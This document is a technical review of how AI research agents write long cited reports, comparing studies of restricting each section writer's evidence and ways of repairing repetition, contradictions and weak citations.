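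When Dietz and colleagues added a filter that removed unsupported citations, their scores rose to between 0.88 and 0.97. But the filter used the same prompt as the track's automatic judge, so a high score was almost certain. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 0.83 to 0.99, and warns that the method is circular. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, the team's filtered runs scored only 0.585 to 0.798, and the median for all submissions was 0.618.

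One of Dietz and colleagues' human-judged comparisons does support keeping some text out of the context. In some runs, the model received the expected answer to each question along with the chunk. Leaving out the expected answer raised support from 0.686 to 0.798, although the reports then covered fewer of the required points. They suspect that the model wrote sentences to fit the expected answer when the chunk didn't fully support it. Chang's writer also invented details that reviewers had asked for. In both cases, the harmful text was a suggestion about what to write, not an extra source.

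Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi (2026), in *From Nuggets to Clusters*, tested whether organising evidence helps. GPT-4o extracted single facts from 20 passages, then wrote an answer either from the plain list or from the facts grouped by subtopic. Human judges gave the grouped version a slightly lower support score, 0.748 against 0.778. The researchers think that grouping encouraged the model to merge precise facts into broader statements. The difference is small, but it suggests that sorting evidence by subject isn't enough to improve support. The experiment doesn't test restriction, because GPT-4o had all the groups in its context at once.

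An answer's wording can affect its support score. In *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, Li and Yu selected 24 of the 100 passages for each question and compressed each one to at most 55 words. Their writer had no more than about 1,300 words of evidence, yet its support score was only 0.578. A second model then shortened the answers from 264 words to 213 on average without changing the citations, and support rose to 0.690. Support improved on seven of the 14 scored questions and fell on none. This gain came entirely from rewriting, so a comparison of two writers should also control for how concisely they write.

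### The comparisons side by side

Each result in the table lists the version with the more focused context or procedure first. TREC support scores give full credit for a supported sentence and half credit for a partially supported one.

| Comparison by | Model and evidence | What differed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, about 67,000 tokens | Section's extracts or all extracts | Citation accuracy | 92.13% against 86.73% |
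| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, about 66,000 tokens | Section's extracts or all extracts | Overall mark for support | 98.69 against 90.95 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, pages each system found | WebWeaver or one agent with its full history | Overall mark for support | 96.70 against 62.32 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5, notes on saved pages | One section per session or one call | RACE | 52.76 against 47.63 |
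| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5, pages each version found | Separate researcher and writer or one agent | RACE | 52.76 against 42.41 |
| Dietz and colleagues | 1,000-character chunks | One chunk per sentence or the median of all teams' systems | Automatic support score | 0.778 against 0.772 |
| Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi | GPT-4o, facts from 20 passages | Facts grouped by subtopic or listed | Human support score | 0.748 against 0.778 |

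Only the first two rows compare assigned evidence with all the evidence using the same model, and both come from a single experiment. Of the two, only citation accuracy was measured by checking statements against pages. None of the seven results is a count of all unsupported claims, cited or not.

In the closest comparison with a mixed result, by Slobodkin and colleagues, giving each sentence only its own spans raised support in summaries but lowered it in answers to questions. Those texts were also short, so the only direct evidence that restriction reduces unsupported claims in long reports is a 5.4-point gain in citation accuracy, which the developers of the restricted system measured with one model.

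## What restriction costs in coherence, and how systems repair it

Separate writers can produce a report in which every section is well supported but the whole is hard to use. Suppose three writers draft the bus report without seeing one another's work. The cost and charging sections repeat the same example of a depot that waited two years for its grid connection. They also contradict each other, because the cost section budgets for 80 buses and the charging section plans for 100. "Charging station" means a whole site in one section and a single plug in another, so a reader can't tell whether "20 stations" and "40 stations" disagree. No section works out whether extra buses or extra chargers would make up for lost winter range more cheaply, because the prices are in the cost section's sources and the range figures are in the winter section's.

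The severity of these problems depends largely on how much of the rest of the report each writer has in its context. LangChain's parallel writers produced disjoint reports. WebWeaver's restricted writer kept the earlier sections in its context, and its reports became more readable.

### Scoring repetition and contradiction

A judge model that reads a whole report often misses repetition. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore have the judge compare two paragraphs at a time. It scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means the paragraphs share no viewpoints, examples or expressions. The report's score is the average over the pairs. The researchers leave out the first and last paragraphs because an introduction or conclusion may reasonably repeat the rest.

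A report with k paragraphs has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of paragraphs, so a 40-paragraph report has 780. Fan and colleagues check at most 30 pairs per report to save computation. They tested 100 reports from each of four commercial research agents in August and September 2025.

| Agent | Average length in tokens | Score (higher means less repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
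| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports contained the least repetition and the longest the most, so to compare two ways of writing fairly, the reports should be of similar length. The judge's scores differed from those of three human experts by an average of 0.31 points. But the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on the same 120 reports, so agreement on new reports is probably lower.

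In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to compare whole sections, which suits restricted writing better because each writer produces a whole section. Their judge looks for repeated facts, examples and arguments even when the wording differs, but doesn't count an example that two sections use to explain different ideas. They exclude summaries, conclusions and very short sections, randomly sample up to 30 pairs, and multiply the average by 25 to get a score out of 100.

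An average can hide serious repetition in a long report. The bus report has three sections, which make three pairs. If one pair is repetitive enough to score 1 and the other two score 4, the report gets 75 out of 100. A 12-section report has 66 pairs. If one pair scored 1 and the rest scored 4, the average would fall only to 98.9, and a sample of 30 pairs would miss the bad one more than half the time. Jia and colleagues therefore also count the pairs that score 0 or 1.

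*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures contradictions by having a judge count the factual and logical conflicts in a report and convert the count into a score out of 100. The score isn't adjusted for length, so a long report can score below a short one that has more conflicts per page.

None of these measures can detect that a comparison is missing from the whole report. A grader can notice the omission only if it has a list of what the report should contain. Two newer tests supply such lists. DeepResearch Bench II has 132 tasks with criteria drawn from expert articles, and ResearchRubrics has 101 requests with 2,593 criteria that experts wrote.

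### Separate writers in LongCat-DeepResearch

Both tests appear in the most detailed published study of a system with separate writers, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. In this system, from the Chinese company Meituan, three planning models each search briefly and propose a plan. A judge model then merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser fills the gaps. For each section, the finished plan gives the scope, the questions to answer, the people or cases to cover, and some sources to start from.

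A separate researcher with its own context then writes each section. It receives the user's request, the whole plan and one assignment, gathers more evidence, and cites its sources in the text. It never receives the text of other sections. The system joins the finished sections without changing them, and editing models then revise the result. Because each researcher collects its own evidence instead of receiving a fixed subset, the system is a more direct test of separate contexts than of assigned evidence.

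In an ablation, the developers gave the same plan to a single researcher, which wrote the whole draft from one research history. They also tested a version with a simpler planning stage (one planner and a reviser) and a version without editors.

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
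| Simpler planning | 44.65 | 74.46 |
| No editors | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Using a single researcher lowered the score by 3.0 points on one test and 0.7 on the other. This favours separate contexts, but the smaller difference could easily be chance, since each report was graded only once. Simplifying the plan lowered the scores more on both tests, so good planning may matter more than separate contexts.

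The comparison has other weaknesses. The single researcher could run roughly as many searches as all the section researchers combined, but the versions used different amounts of computation. The questions came from subsets that the developers had already inspected. The full system's score of 48.68 also appears elsewhere in the report as an older LongCat model's score on all 132 tasks. That may be a coincidence, but if someone copied the number from there, the versions in the ablation didn't all answer the same questions.

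A broader comparison kept the older model but changed the entire workflow. An agent that researched in one history and then wrote the report directly scored 33.13 on DeepResearch Bench II and 60.33 on ResearchRubrics. With LongCat-DeepResearch's workflow, the same model scored 48.68 and 71.90. These gains are much larger than those in the ablation, but the simpler agent also lacked the shared plan and the editors.

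The developers also tested planning separately. Merging three plans instead of using one raised the share of required points that the plan covered from 53.8% to 60.5%. It also raised the finished reports' score on ResearchRubrics from 81.67 to 85.13. Two further rounds of criticism and revision raised the plan's coverage to 62.5%, but the reports scored slightly lower, at 84.89.

None of these experiments shows whether separate contexts reduce unsupported claims. The developers didn't report FACT results, so the system has no published citation accuracy. They also hadn't finished checking factual support and readability separately for the versions in the ablation. The system scored 65.00 on the ResearchRubrics criteria for citation quality, close to ChatGPT's research agent at 64.43 and Claude's at 67.27. These scores measure how well each system met experts' criteria, not the share of its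 citations that the cited pages support.

The system's readability was weaker than its content. On the original DeepResearch Bench, it scored higher than ChatGPT's, Claude's and Gemini's agents for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction-following, but its readability score of 49.96 was below the 51.51 for ChatGPT's agent and 51.35 for Claude's. The gap was wider on Meituan's own test, where the system matched ChatGPT's agent on content (87.11 against 87.10) but scored 52.99 for presentation, against 74.64.

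The developers acknowledge that the reports can be long, dense or repetitive, which they link to prioritizing coverage. Writing the parts separately is also a plausible cause, but the comparison can't show how much it contributed because the rival products use different models and tools.

### One finding in two sections

One of the system's reports, on managing investments with AI, shows how writing subsections separately leads to repetition. Its plan had 19 subsections. One covered the capital asset pricing model, in which an investment's expected return depends on how strongly it moves with the whole market. Another covered the three-factor model, which economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French proposed as an alternative.

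Both sections used Fama and French's 1992 finding that sensitivity to the market did not explain differences in average returns. It served as evidence against the older theory in one section and as the reason to develop a new one in the other. Neither writer had made a mistake, and neither could have known how much detail the other would give.

An editing model read the whole draft and assigned the full account to the section on the three-factor model. A second editing model then shortened the passage in the other section and added a cross-reference. The repair was sensible but left a small flaw, because the cross-reference points to "S1.5", a label from the plan that doesn't appear in the heading in the finished report.

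Editing can also resolve contradictions. In a report on online learning, a table listed one study as covering the "Arab Region" with 3,348 participants, while the detailed discussion gave its sample as 280 students and 50 staff in Jordan. An editor corrected the table to match the discussion.

To measure the overall effect, the developers had GPT-5.5 compare each edited report with its unedited draft. On their scale, 50 means no preference and higher numbers favour the edited version. Reports edited for one round by the original editor scored 50.00. The developers then built a stronger editor that also received source excerpts and instructions to check facts. Its reports scored 50.42 after one round, 53.33 after two and 53.96 after three.

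The last figure is an average of two opposite results. On ResearchRubrics questions, three rounds of editing scored 62.5, a clear improvement. On DeepResearch Bench II questions, they scored about 45.4, meaning the judge preferred the unedited drafts. The judging was automatic, with no human readers, and the developers had enlarged the question set after seeing early results. Editing finished drafts is therefore an uncertain way to recover readability.

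### What each writer sees of the other sections

A system can also try to prevent these problems while its writers draft the sections. The simplest way is to give every writer the same plan, as LongCat-DeepResearch does. For the bus report, a plan could set the fleet size at 100 buses, define "charging station", and assign the grid connection to one section.

But a plan finalized before the detailed research starts can't include what the writers discover later. In a LongCat-DeepResearch report on AI and jobs, the plan left out two studies that the grader required. No section included them, and the report scored zero for information recall despite being more than 121,000 characters long. Writers can just as easily miss a comparison that isn't in the plan, because each works only on its own assignment.

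Writing the sections in order lets each writer receive a summary of the earlier ones. In Ma and colleagues' system, the writer receives the titles, summaries and subsection headings of the earlier sections, along with research notes for its own section, and can search for more evidence if the notes are insufficient. The table compares this system with Anthropic's product, Claude with web search, both using Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

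| Measure | Claude with web search | System with summaries of earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Support for cited statements | 47.53 | 51.20 |
| Writing quality | 69.37 | 69.88 |
| Consistency | 84.00 | 76.20 |

The system with summaries had slightly better-supported statements but more contradictions. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. This explanation is likely, because the measure counts conflicts without adjusting for length. The two systems also differ in many other ways, and the researchers tested removing the research notes but not the summaries, so it is unclear whether the summaries prevented some contradictions or had no effect.

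*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) compared different amounts of earlier text. The system writes reports from confidential documents using small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. For each section, the writer receives five passages of evidence, a summary of the previous section in a sentence or two, and a summary of the whole report so far.

With no earlier text, the reports drifted, and later sections left out or contradicted established facts. With the full earlier text, quality fell in longer documents because the models, which had about 7 billion parameters, couldn't use that much context well. The two summaries worked best. Singh gives no figures for these results, so the size of each effect is unknown. The full text may also reduce quality only in small models.

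Jia and colleagues' system, Nomad, gives its writer much more context for each section: the outline, a statement of the report's main argument and all the text so far. Nomad still repeated itself more than both of the agents they compared it with, which suggests that repetition doesn't come mainly from not seeing earlier sections. In the table, higher scores mean the sections were more distinct, with less repetition.

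| Subject and sources | GPT Researcher | OpenAI's o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and development, supplied documents | 71.9 | 73.0 | 61.1 |
| AI agents, supplied documents | 85.8 | 69.9 | 63.6 |
| Health and development, web search only | 75.4 | 71.3 | 56.7 |
| AI agents, web search only | 85.7 | 70.5 | 57.2 |

Part of the reason is probably that each Nomad report develops a single finding. The outline for one report, on investing in health workers, included a table of evidence, projections, recommendations and a timeline. All four depend on the same few figures, such as a shortage of 11 million workers, so some repetition was almost inevitable. Using GPT-5 instead of o3 for the research made the reports better overall but slightly more repetitive. Access to the earlier text helps a writer avoid repetition, but an outline that requires the same facts in four places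 will still produce it.

Nomad has a more promising approach to comparisons that nobody has planned. Before research begins, a model lists the concepts in each document, and the system links documents that share a concept. Another model then reads the documents on one concept together and looks for contradictions or surprising connections. For the bus report, the manufacturer's brochure and the January trial would both appear under "range", even though one is about prices and the other about winter. Jia and colleagues expect a model to find such connections more easily in a small group of documents than in the whole collection, but they haven't yet tested this part of the system separately.

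Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogGen*, argue against fixing conflicts in the text as they arise, because each local correction can create another conflict and the process may never settle. Suppose the winter section shows that the city needs 100 buses, so an editor changes the cost section, which had assumed 80. The charging section still plans for 80. When its writer recalculates, they find that the grid can support only 90, so the cost section has to change again.

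In CogGen, writers work on all the sections in parallel and can read the shared outline but not change it. A reviewing model then reads the complete draft and collects the conflicts. The planner resolves them in the outline, and the writers produce a new draft from it. To avoid endless revision, the system accepts a new version only if the reviewer rates it clearly better. In the bus report, the planner would settle the fleet size once, and every section would then use it. Changing the outline takes more work than editing a few sentences, because it can require new text in several sections.

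A system could also share information only between sections that depend on each other. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* mentions a research agent for businesses, by Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), that shares information according to such dependencies. In the bus report, the winter section would pass its range figure to the cost section, and the cost section would pass the fleet size to the charging section. Each writer's context would stay short, but the system would have to identify the dependencies correctly. If it failed to identify that range affects the number of chargers, the charging section would never receive the range figure.

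### How repairs bring errors back

Any model that rewrites a section can introduce the errors that restriction was meant to prevent. LongCat-DeepResearch's original section editors worked from facts and citations already in the draft, without the sources, and so does the model that joins SearchArt's chapters.

An editor with access to the sources can still weaken a report's citations. In a LongCat-DeepResearch report on universal basic income, the stronger editor reorganised the material into clearer sections on individual pilot schemes, which satisfied a criterion for structure. But the new text attributed its figures to sources less clearly and failed a more important criterion for citations. The report's overall score fell by 1.25 points.

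In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they asked research agents to revise whole reports. The agents could damage sound content while responding to new feedback. LangChain's agent improved its coverage, but its citations became less accurate.

LongCat-DeepResearch limits this damage by having each editor rewrite only one section, though the editor can still damage sound sentences within it. Singh's system checks each claim against the documents, and if fewer than 80% have support, a model revises only the sentences that failed the check.

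Summaries can spread errors as well. Singh's system updates its summaries only after a section passes the check, which keeps many mistakes out. But up to a fifth of the claims in a passing section can lack support, and any of them could enter the summary, where the next writer would treat it as established fact. If the summary includes an unsupported claim that a bus lasts fifteen years, for example, a later section might use that figure to calculate the bus's yearly cost.

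Merging finished texts can also introduce invented claims, because the merging model has to supply the connections between them. For example, one summary might state that buses covered 200 kilometres in a January trial, and another that the depot charges its buses overnight. A model joining them could write the plausible claim that buses must return to charge at midday in winter, but the summaries don't support this without information about route lengths. Wikipedia editors found invented connections of this kind in STORM's articles, which also joined separately written sections.

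Nomad merges whole reports into what Jia and colleagues call meta-reports, and qualifications can disappear in the process. A model first extracts the highlights of each report and writes an analysis of 500 to 1,000 words for each theme. The system then restores evidence from the full reports, starting with the shortest, until it reaches a length limit. Finally, it condenses the analysis to 300 to 500 words and expands it into a new report.

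If the highlights omit that a figure came from one small trial, and the full report is too long to include, the restoring step can't add that qualification back. The meta-report links its claims to the earlier reports, so a reader can still trace the figure, but only by following two sets of citations. Jia and colleagues leave a proper evaluation of meta-reports to future work.

A system that checks claims against the original sources should therefore do so after the last edit, or at least check every sentence an editor has changed.

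### Which reports suit restricted writing

In 2025, researchers studying the division of long tasks distinguished three kinds of loss, which help explain why restriction suits some reports better than others. Some loss comes from dependence, when one part needs information from another. Some comes from confusion, which grows as the model's input gets longer. The rest comes from merging the parts imperfectly.

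Suppose that a writer with n tokens of evidence loses C(n) points of quality to confusion. Dividing the evidence equally among k sections reduces that loss to C(n/k), but adds a loss D from dependence and a loss M from merging. If these losses simply add up, division is worthwhile when

C(n) − C(n/k) > D + M.

In a hypothetical example, a report describes how 30 cities bought electric buses, with 30,000 tokens of evidence on each city. Together, the evidence comes to 900,000 tokens, which would confuse most models. If dividing it reduces the loss from confusion from 15 points to 3, the gain is 12 points. The cities' stories hardly depend on one another, so dependence might subtract 1 point and merging 2. Restriction would then have a net gain of 9 points, making it clearly the better choice.

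The original bus report has only 36,000 tokens of evidence. Giving each section 12,000 might reduce the loss from confusion by 1 point, from 4 to 3. But the sections depend on each other, because winter range affects the number of buses, which affects both the cost and the chargers. If division loses 6 points from this dependence and 2 from merging, it loses 8 points in order to gain 1.

Restriction suits catalogues, country profiles and surveys of separate products, especially when there is a lot of evidence on each item. It suits recommendations, forecasts and cost estimates less well, because a change in one assumption affects everything that follows.

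A shared plan or a summary of earlier sections lowers D. A final edit can also lower D, but it raises M whenever the editor damages a sound claim. This is a reason to settle the fleet size in the outline rather than correct it later in three finished sections.

Many reports contain both kinds of material. In the report on 30 cities, a separate writer could describe each city from its own evidence, while the writer of the final comparison would receive all the descriptions and the source passages behind their main figures. Before choosing a design, a developer could count the points in the outline that need a fact from another section. If there are only a few, the planner can assign the extra sources to those points individually.
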